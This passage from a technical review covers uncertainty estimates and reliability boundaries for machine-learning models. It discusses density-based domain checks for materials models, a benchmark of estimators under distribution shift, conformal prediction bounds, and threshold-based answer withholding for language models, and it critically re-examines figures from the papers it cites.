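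Density identified bad predictions with an F1 score of 1.00 in 16 of the 20 combinations and at least 0.76 in the others. It identified bad error bars less reliably, scoring above 0.7 in only 11 combinations. The type of model made a large difference. Random forests scored 1.00 on all five datasets, while linear models did so on none.

The results for random forests show where each kind of failure begins.

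| Dataset | Share with acceptable predictions | Share with acceptable error bars | Cutoff for *d*, predictions | Cutoff for *d*, error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in metals | 53% | 18% | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Reactor steel | 64% | 43% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Steel strength | 47% | 33% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Superconductors | 45% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Artificial data | 67% | 29% | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Acceptable error bars were rarer than acceptable predictions in 18 of the 20 combinations and equally common in the other two. The stricter cutoff probably explains part of this. Still, a user of the diffusion model who based the boundary on prediction error would accept materials with a *d* of 0.7, where the predictions beat the average but the error bars are unreliable. If a controller or an engineer acts on the error bar, the boundary has to be based on miscalibration.

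### How far to trust the scores

The perfect scores are probably inflated. Schultz and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same groups they used to score it, and they acknowledge that this can lead to overfitting. They also formed the groups by *d*, so some information about *d* leaked into the labels.

They therefore ran another test on individual materials, which needs no groups. The F1 score was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but a cutoff can score that high without rejecting anything. If 62% of materials are in domain, accepting every material gives an F1 score of 0.77. In seven of the 20 combinations, the chosen cutoff accepted practically everything, since the precision equals the share of materials that were in domain and the recall is 1.00.

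A comparison over all possible cutoffs is more informative. In all 20 combinations, density did better than accepting everything, although the improvement was small for one superconductor model. Density therefore contains information about errors, but the F1 score is a poor way to choose a boundary for safety. A developer can require a minimum precision instead, though this reduces coverage. When Schultz and colleagues defined the domain of the diffusion model by chemical similarity and required 95% precision, the cutoff fell to 0.45 and the model accepted only 20% of the suitable materials.

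Density also becomes less useful as the number of features grows. In one test, going from 25 or 50 features to larger sets of up to 1,000 lowered the F1 score by about 0.09. No boundary helps if the error bars are wrong everywhere. When Schultz and colleagues left out the rescaling step, every group was out of domain, including the most familiar one.

### Materials databases and atomic simulations

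In *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to 33 properties, from the strength of steel to the electrical conductivity of ceramics, using datasets of 137 to 9,646 materials. A user receives a prediction, a calibrated error bar and guidance on whether the material is in the model's domain. They argue that a useful model needs all three, and say that few published models provide both a reliable error bar and reliable domain guidance. They left out models that work directly on atomic structure, partly because nobody had validated the density method for such models.

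Other researchers have since reproduced the link between density and bad error bars. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) describes a search for materials that hold their electrons unusually tightly or loosely. In that search, errors were larger and error bars were less reliable at greater density distances.

*A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (Willimetz and Grajciar, 2025) calculates the density around each atom instead of each material. The models are neural networks used in atomic simulations to replace slow quantum calculations of the forces between atoms. The density score averages the kernels of the 100 most similar atomic environments in the training data. It is close to 1 for a familiar environment and close to 0 for an unfamiliar one.

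In one simulation, a cluster of six platinum atoms sat on a thin silica layer, a kind of surface that was rare in the training data. The density method's lowest score for any atom fell almost to zero just as one model in an ensemble began to disagree with the others. The average over all atoms stayed close to 1, so a check on the whole structure would have missed the problem. The density method took less than a minute to check 228,000 atoms against a database of 4 million, compared with more than seven minutes for an ensemble of five models.

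Willimetz and Grajciar also compared the score with actual errors for three zeolites, which are porous minerals. The mean errors in a predicted magnetic resonance signal were 0.60, 0.72 and 1.86 parts per million, and the corresponding density scores were 0.85, 0.72 and 0.25. Lower scores went with larger errors, as expected, but there were only three cases. The score is also not an error bar, so developers would have to fit a curve to known errors to convert a density of 0.25 into an expected error, as Farhad and colleagues did for traffic signs.

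### Twelve estimators under increasing shift

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 estimators on seven engineering datasets to test what happens without a separate boundary. Every estimator had to give ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time, and the developers could tune it only on data from the training conditions.

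They graded the shift in three steps, using a physical variable such as the age of concrete or the speed of a ship:

- *No shift.* Training and test cases come from the same conditions at random.
- *Soft shift.* The training data contain mostly low values of the variable and the test data mostly high ones, but both cover the full range. A case one standard deviation above the mean has an 18% chance of being in the training data, and a case one below has an 82% chance.
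- *Hard shift.* On five datasets, the test data begin where the training data end. For example, the models learn from concrete up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older concrete. On the other two, the regime changes: jet engines develop a new fault, or an air-quality sensor goes through its first winter.

The table shows average interval coverage across the datasets. The last column gives the average interval width as a share of the full range of true values.

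| Estimator | No shift | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
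| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Quantile neural network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal quantile trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal quantile trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%* | 36% |

\* Only for the inputs it answered, on the four datasets where it answered any.

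Under soft shift, the averages fell only slightly, but most estimators did 5 to 10 percentage points worse in their worst subgroup. On three datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shift variable, so the ranges failed most often far from the training data.

Under hard shift, none of the 11 estimators that always answer averaged close to 95% interval coverage. Average coverage was much lower when inputs lay beyond the training range (46%) than when the regime changed (81%). Larger prediction errors were associated with greater loss of coverage (rank correlation 0.74). Lawal and colleagues found no estimator consistently better than the others under hard shift, although seven datasets are too few to rule out real differences.

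### Three ways to fail beyond the data

Estimators based on decision trees give a constant output beyond the last threshold in the training data. In one dataset, they were trained to predict the heating demand of buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25%, then tested on buildings with a ratio of 40%. Two of them predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Their prediction intervals did not shift either, and covered between 2% and 4% of the true values. Conformal calibration did not help, because it sets the interval width from errors on buildings that the trees had predicted well.

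A *Gaussian process* assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and a function called a kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance. Far from the data, the process returns to its starting assumptions and its predicted ranges widen. On a ship engine dataset, one kernel gave ranges that contained every true value but were twice as wide as the full spread of true values. Switching to a kernel that scored better in tuning on the training conditions lowered coverage, the share of true values inside the predicted ranges, to 80%. For heating demand, the same kind of switch raised coverage from 8% to 48%. The training data could not show which kernel would work outside the training conditions.

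A *deep ensemble* is a set of neural networks whose predicted range widens when they disagree. The networks usually disagreed more where the error was larger (median rank correlation 0.65), but their disagreement was too small relative to the error.

Error bars on unfamiliar inputs may be too wide rather than too narrow. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) found wider ranges and more miscalibration outside the training domain, which suggests that the error bars there were too wide. Conformal recalibration improved one estimator but had little effect on others or made them worse. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem by multiplying all error bars outside that domain by a constant.

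### Why the conformal guarantee weakens

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits how much the conformal guarantee can lose when the calibration cases and the new case are not exchangeable. For independent cases, Simeone and Romano give the limit as

P(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α − 2Σ*wᵢ*·TV*ᵢ*.

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of calibration case *i*, and TV*ᵢ* is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of that case and the new one. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) defines this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. For example, if the distance is 0.05 and 10% of calibration images show fog, the chance of fog in a new image is between 5% and 15%.

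With α = 0.1, weights that sum to 1 and a distance of 0.05 for every calibration case, the guarantee drops from 90% to 1 − 0.1 − 2 × 0.05, or 80%. The factor of two is there because the proof swaps a calibration case with the new case, so the shift matters in both positions. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives the exact version, in which the calibration weights sum to slightly less than 1 because the new case also gets a share of the weight. With 99 equally weighted calibration cases, the guarantee is 80.1%.

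*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that if all calibration cases come from a single distribution, the loss is at most the distance itself. The guarantee in the example is then 85%. The paper adds that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing both distributions, so developers can rarely calculate the guarantee for a real shift.

These limits describe the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. If the shift variable in the engineering benchmark were normally distributed, the total variation distance under soft shift would be about 0.47. The better limit would then guarantee only 48% interval coverage, but split conformal prediction achieved 89%. When all the test data lie beyond the end of the training data, the distance is 1 and no coverage is guaranteed.

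Developers can recover part of the loss by giving less weight to calibration cases that probably differ from the new one. Suppose half the cases are old, with a distance of 0.10, and half are recent, with a distance of 0.02. With equal weights and α = 0.1, the first formula guarantees 78%. Giving the recent half 90% of the weight raises the guarantee to about 84%.

Exchangeability can also fail without any change in conditions. The jet-engine dataset contains many measurements of each engine, so when Lawal and colleagues assigned measurements at random to training and calibration, most engines appeared in both. This made the calibration errors too small, and the interval coverage of split conformal prediction on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. In the worst subgroup, it fell from 90% to 78%. Keeping all of an engine's measurements in one set avoided this.

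### An estimator that withholds answers

Weighted conformal prediction, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), restores the full guarantee by giving each calibration case a weight. This weight, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times as common that kind of input is in operation as in calibration. If fog makes up 5% of the calibration images and 15% of those in operation, each foggy image counts three times. The guarantee holds if developers know these ratios, the calibration data cover every kind of input and the relation between input and output has not changed.

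The new input has a weight too. If its weight is more than 5% of the total, no finite range can reach 95%, and the method returns an infinite one, which amounts to withholding the answer. With 100 calibration cases of weight 1, an input of weight 5 gets a finite range, but one of weight 6 does not. The method therefore has a built-in cutoff that nobody has to set separately.

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that a smaller effective sample size makes interval coverage more variable. Some theoretical guarantees depend only on the largest ratio and can therefore be far too pessimistic. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is 21 in one region and about 0.99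 elsewhere. Such a guarantee is then as weak as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although the effective sample size falls by only about a sixth.

In the benchmark, the method answered almost every input under soft shift when the effective sample size was above 120. On a yacht dataset with an effective sample size of 7, it withheld 76% of its answers. Even with equal weights, a finite 95% range requires at least 19 calibration cases. When Lawal and colleagues used the exact ratios on six datasets, the method withheld slightly more answers (28% instead of 26%), so the withholding was due to small samples, not to errors in estimating the ratios.

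Under hard shift, the method withheld 85% of its answers on average, and 98% on the five datasets where inputs lay beyond the training range. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response, because the calibration data contain no information about those inputs. But they add that withholding an answer only passes the decision to someone else. They recommend reporting how often the method withholds answers and planning what to do when it does, such as using a cautious default, asking an expert or taking a measurement.

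The remaining ranges were not always reliable. For concrete, the method gave a range for only 3% of the inputs, about eight in each run, and 67% of those ranges contained the true value.

### Is a separate boundary necessary?

The argument for relying on the estimator alone, familiar from toxicity prediction, is that a range that widens where there is little evidence is more informative than a label of "inside" or "outside". A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel widens its ranges according to the positions of the training inputs, so it already contains a kind of density measure.

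Some developers use the estimator's own uncertainty to define the domain. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) does this for molecules that bind radioactive metals. The model predicts a variance along with each value, and most of the largest errors fell outside the resulting domain. Its error bars were well calibrated overall, but they could still be wrong for the least familiar molecules.

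The benchmark supports this argument when the training data cover the conditions of use. Under soft shift, the conformal Gaussian process and the weighted conformal method kept interval coverage at 94% and 95%, and at 90% or more in the worst subgroup. A fixed boundary within those conditions would have withheld useful answers.

Beyond the training range, the argument fails for every estimator that always returns an estimate. The Gaussian process widened its ranges enough with some kernels but not with others, and nobody could choose the kernel from the available data. Even ranges that were wide enough could be too wide to use, so the user would still need a cutoff for the width.

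A much simpler check would have worked better on the five datasets with inputs beyond the training range. The shift variable was one of the model's inputs, so an upper limit on it, set at the top of the training range, would have rejected every test case, including the few for which the weighted method gave unreliable answers. But such a limit also rejects good predictions. For a power plant in hot weather, for example, the typical error grew by only 40% beyond the training range.

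As with molecules, developers can therefore combine the two approaches by setting an outer limit where the training data end and using adaptive ranges inside it. If no single variable marks that limit, they can use data density to draw it.

Neither approach can reliably detect a change in the relation between input and output. The air-quality sensor estimates carbon monoxide from the responses of five chemical sensors. In winter, at most 1.6% of the readings for each input fell outside that input's earlier range, but the same sensor responses now corresponded to different concentrations. From December to March, the Gaussian process's intervals had monthly coverage of 69% to 74%, compared with at least 93% on held-out data from before the winter. Engineers could have discovered this only by comparing some winter estimates with readings from a reference instrument.

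## Language models: declining questions by estimated error

A language model takes free text, so developers cannot list the questions it may receive or set limits on them as engineers do for altitude or engine power. They can instead let the model attempt every question, estimate the probability that each answer is wrong, and set the boundary of the scope by withholding answers for which that probability is above a threshold.

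### A predictor and a selector

In selective prediction, a *predictor* *f* produces an answer *f*(*x*) for each input *x*, and a *selector* *g* gives 1 if the system should return that answer and 0 if it should withhold it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure the result with two quantities:

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)].

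The true answer is *y*, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs. Most selectors accept an input if a confidence score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers both the share of inputs accepted and the selective risk.

The idea of withholding an answer when the estimated error is high is much older than language models. Chow (1957) assigned weights to the errors, rejections and correct readings of machines that read printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a withheld answer a penalty of *c*. If the probability of an error is *e*, the average penalty for answering is *e*, so the system should answer only when *e* is below *c*.

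Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that if a system rejects inputs whose estimated probability of error, *e*, exceeds a limit, its error rate can be calculated from how its rejection rate changes with that limit. For example, if raising the limit from 9% to 10% admits another 2% of inputs, about 9.5% of those will be answered wrongly, which adds about 0.19% of all inputs to the error rate. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without checking any answers, but only if the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when these probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

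*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) introduced the term "selective classification" and analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied the approach to deep neural networks. They point out that costs are often hard to specify, for instance when an autopilot disengages, so they set a target for the selective risk and seek the highest coverage that keeps the risk within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model.

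A target for the selective risk limits only the average error probability of the returned answers. A system with a selective risk of 4% may therefore return some answers with a much higher error probability, as long as safer answers keep the average at 4%. Chow's rule with *c* = 4% instead withholds every answer whose error probability is above 4%.

### Choosing the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv use the confidence score only to rank the answers and count actual errors to set the threshold:

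1. Let the model answer *m* labelled inputs from outside its training data, and sort the answers by confidence.
2. Try the median confidence as the threshold. Count the *n* accepted answers and the *k* errors among them.
3. Find the upper bound *b* on the error rate. This is the value at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors in *n* answers has fallen to δ′.
4. If *b* is below the target, try a lower threshold. Otherwise, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, and stop after log₂ *m* steps, rounded up.

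Each additional step raises the chance that a sample passes by luck, so the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability δ by the number of steps to get δ′.

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 labelled questions, a target error rate of 4% and a confidence level of 95%. The search takes ten steps, so each bound must hold with 99.5% confidence. The search ends at a threshold where the model answers 600 questions and gets 12 wrong. The measured error rate is 2% and the upper bound is just under 4%, so the threshold passes.

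Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network was wrong on about 6.5% of the images when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On the larger ImageNet collection, they report a guaranteed error rate of 2% with almost 60% of the images answered, where an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

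All these guarantees have a stated confidence level of 99.9%, but the CIFAR-10 figures do not support it. For the 1% target, the calibration data contained about 3,900 accepted images, 31 of them misclassified. With the allowed 0.1% chance of failure divided over 13 steps, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, while the reported bound is 0.99%. Even for a single threshold fixed in advance, a bound of 0.99% would have only about 88% confidence.

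### Nine errors in a rare subject

Suppose 60 of the 600 answered questions in the example concern maritime law, and these contain 9 of the 12 errors. The error rate is then 15% for maritime law and 0.6% for everything else, so the overall rate of 2% doesn't describe either group. A shipping lawyer who relies on the system faces an error rate almost four times the target.

The developer could withhold all answers on maritime law, which would lower coverage from 60% to 54%. A stricter threshold for this subject alone might keep some of these answers, but the developer has too few questions on it to justify one. Even with no errors, the developer would need 74 accepted answers to support a 4% bound on the error rate at 95% confidence.

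Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, published a method for such cases in July 2026. It arranges groups of questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below them, and levels of difficulty within each subject:

1. For each of the smallest groups, find the most permissive threshold whose upper bound meets the target. Divide δ by the number of groups in the tree, so that all the bounds hold together.
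2. Set aside the calibration questions that these thresholds accept, and calibrate the next larger groups on the rest.
3. For a new question, try the threshold of its smallest group. If that group has no valid threshold or the question fails it, try the next larger group. Withhold the answer if every threshold fails.

Setting accepted questions aside prevents easy questions from hiding errors on hard ones. In the example, the threshold for the other subjects accepts 540 questions with 3 errors. Maritime law has no valid threshold, so its questions fall back to the threshold for all questions. If the developer had calibrated that threshold on the full 1,000 questions, it would still accept the 60 maritime questions with 9 errors. With the 540 set aside, the upper bound on the error rate for those 60 is about 25% at 95% confidence, so the developer must choose a stricter threshold. However,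 the resulting guarantee covers the remaining questions as a whole, so a small group among them could still exceed the target error rate.

Dividing δ also raises the number of questions each group needs. With a target of 10% and a confidence level of 95%, a single group needs 29 error-free answers, while each group in a tree of five needs 44.

### What the group thresholds achieved

Salem and colleagues tested three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions with four options each. The confidence score was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The target was 10% at 95% confidence. The results are averages over 500 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves. The dataset had no subject labels, so they grouped the questions into three difficulty levels based on the model's own confidence.

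| Model | Error rate at full coverage | Coverage, one threshold | Error rate, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Error rate, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

With one threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of the trials, about twice as often as the confidence level allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a loose bound caused by the small calibration set, but a loose bound would make such failures rarer. A more likely cause is that they chose among 100 thresholds without dividing δ by the number they tried. Also, whenever the calibration half contained few errors, the test half contained more. With group thresholds, the error rate never exceeded the target for Qwen and Llama, and exceeded it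 in 3% of trials for Gemma.

The single threshold did much worse when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the questions hard. It exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Separate thresholds for the three levels reduced these rates to 0%, 0% and 11%. The single threshold also failed in 31% to 39% of trials when a different model's confidence defined the difficulty, so the problem does not come from how they formed the groups.

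Most of the improvement from group thresholds came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made a single threshold strict enough to answer the same share of questions, it protected the worst group about equally well in five of six comparisons. This is probably because the groups were bands of the confidence score, so separate thresholds accept nearly the same questions as one strict threshold. The group method finds a safe setting automatically, whereas the matched threshold required knowing the right share in advance.

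Subjects such as maritime law are a different kind of group, because a model can be equally confident about two subjects but much less accurate in one. The harder MMLU-Pro benchmark has real subjects, but it barely tested this because the models withheld most of their answers. Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56% of the questions and withheld almost all their answers. Llama's coverage was 9.1% with one threshold and 2.7% with the group thresholds, and its worst group still exceeded the target by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

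### Recalibrating on the accepted inputs

Withholding answers changes the population an estimate describes. Suppose the 400 withheld answers in the example contain 140 errors. The model is then wrong on 15.2% of all questions but on only 2% of those it answers. A developer who applied the overall rate to the returned answers would overstate their error rate almost eightfold.

Prediction sets have the same problem. A developer might calibrate them on all 1,000 questions to contain the true answer 90% of the time, but find that they contain it for 98% of the accepted questions and 78% of the withheld ones. Users would then get larger sets than they need. If the selector used a criterion other than confidence, such as favouring short questions, the sets for accepted questions could instead be too small.

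Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, trace the problem to exchangeability. A selection threshold computed only from the calibration cases treats them differently from the new case, so the accepted cases are no longer interchangeable with it. Their method restores the symmetry:

1. Compute the selection threshold from the confidence scores of the calibration inputs and the new input together. This step does not need the new input's true answer.
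2. If the new input passes, keep only the calibration cases that also pass.
3. Calibrate the prediction sets on those cases.

With 600 accepted calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the sets may miss the true answer in at most 59 cases. The printed formula rounds up where it should round down, so it allows 60 misses and guarantees slightly less than 90% coverage.

This version must recompute the thresholds for every new input, so Xu and colleagues offer a second that computes them once and adds a safety margin. Its guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level. On CIFAR-10 and a set of retinal photographs, the two versions performed almost identically and met a target of 10%. But with the second version, the sets for retinal photographs contained on average about 2.6 of the five possible disease levels, which would often leave a doctor undecided.

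The experiments did not include language models, but the method needs only scores, so it would also work for multiple-choice questions. The method gives no guarantee for the withheld inputs, which have to go to a person or another model.

### Less evidence, nearly the same confidence

A threshold is useful during operation only if confidence falls when answers become less reliable. Ortiz (2026) tested this in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepts images and text. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and gave a confidence level for each answer. It received up to 18 frames of each video in one condition and six in the other.

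Without a threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, while the median confidence stayed at 0.9. The table shows the results for a fixed threshold of 0.71.

| Questions | Coverage, 18 frames | Coverage, 6 frames | Error rate among accepted, 18 frames | Error rate among accepted, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.7% | 53.7% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Causal (why or how) | 57% | 40% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
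| Temporal (order of events) | 53% | 40% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Descriptive (what, who, where) | 81% | 81% | 7.4% | 13.6% |

Ortiz concludes that the model does not recognise when it lacks evidence, because a 67% cut in frames hardly changed its confidence. But removing two thirds of the frames does not remove two thirds of the relevant information. Without a threshold, the error rate rose by about four percentage points and the average confidence fell by about three, so the two changes roughly matched. The threshold also worked overall, because the system withheld more answers and those it returned were as reliable as before. It would have withheld Ortiz's main example of overconfidence, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70.

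The breakdown by type of question is more worrying. Coverage for descriptive questions did not change, but the error rate among accepted answers nearly doubled, from 6 errors to 11 in 81 answers. Chance could explain a difference this small. If the effect is real, it does not show in the stable overall rate, much as the errors on maritime law did not show in the 2% figure.

Ortiz also measured confidence by the probability the model gave to its chosen option. When the model saw only frames from the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. This result supports Ortiz's conclusion better than the stated confidence does. Ortiz recommends monitoring the number of frames and the part of the video they cover. This check does not depend on the model's confidence, just as a GPS check does not depend on the sign detector.

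### The circularity objection

Using a confidence score as the boundary looks circular, because the score decides where developers may rely on that same score. If a model's wrong answers about maritime law have high confidence scores, they will be well inside the boundary. Monitors based on a runway detector's internal values have a similar weakness.

The labelled calibration set addresses part of this objection. Developers use it to count how many answers at or above each threshold are wrong, so they do not have to trust a stated confidence of 0.9. With enough calibration data, a score that ranks answers badly mainly reduces the share of questions the model answers. For example, Salem and colleagues tried a score from a simple classifier trained to predict whether Qwen's answers were correct. The resulting threshold kept the average error rate low but accepted only 5% of the questions.

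Recalibrating a badly ranked score does not recover the lost coverage. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that an adjustment cannot correct ranking errors if it preserves the order of the scores. If a developer lowers every 0.9 to 0.7 and every 0.8 to 0.6, the same answers still rank highest.

The calibration labels must also be correct. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of them at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. Most answers were correct, so the reversals mainly added apparent errors, which made the threshold stricter and lowered the error rate as well. Labelling mistakes that hide real errors, like those in the stop-sign example, would instead make the threshold too permissive.

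A calibrated threshold controls the error rate only for inputs like those in the calibration set. Salem and colleagues kept Qwen's threshold but changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the target. Recalibrating on questions asked with the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but only 36% of answers were then accepted. For Llama and Gemma, the same change of prompt lowered the error rate. More calibration questions with the old prompt would not have revealed either effect, and the conformal bound under shift helps only if developers know how large the shift is.

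Developers therefore need information from outside the score. They can record the calibration set's prompt, language and document type, and withhold answers or recalibrate when one of these changes. Recalibration can require fairly few labelled questions. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama's threshold for ARC Challenge from scratch, 25 labelled questions were too few to accept any answers, but 50 gave 28% coverage and 500 gave 70%.

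Some changes in free text leave no such record, so developers also have to check a sample of recent answers. A random sample of 100 would probably reveal a rise in the error rate from 7% to 20%. It would be much less useful for maritime law, because only about ten of the answers would be on that subject and only one or two of those would be wrong. Developers would have to sample maritime law separately, which they could do only if they already suspected a problem there.
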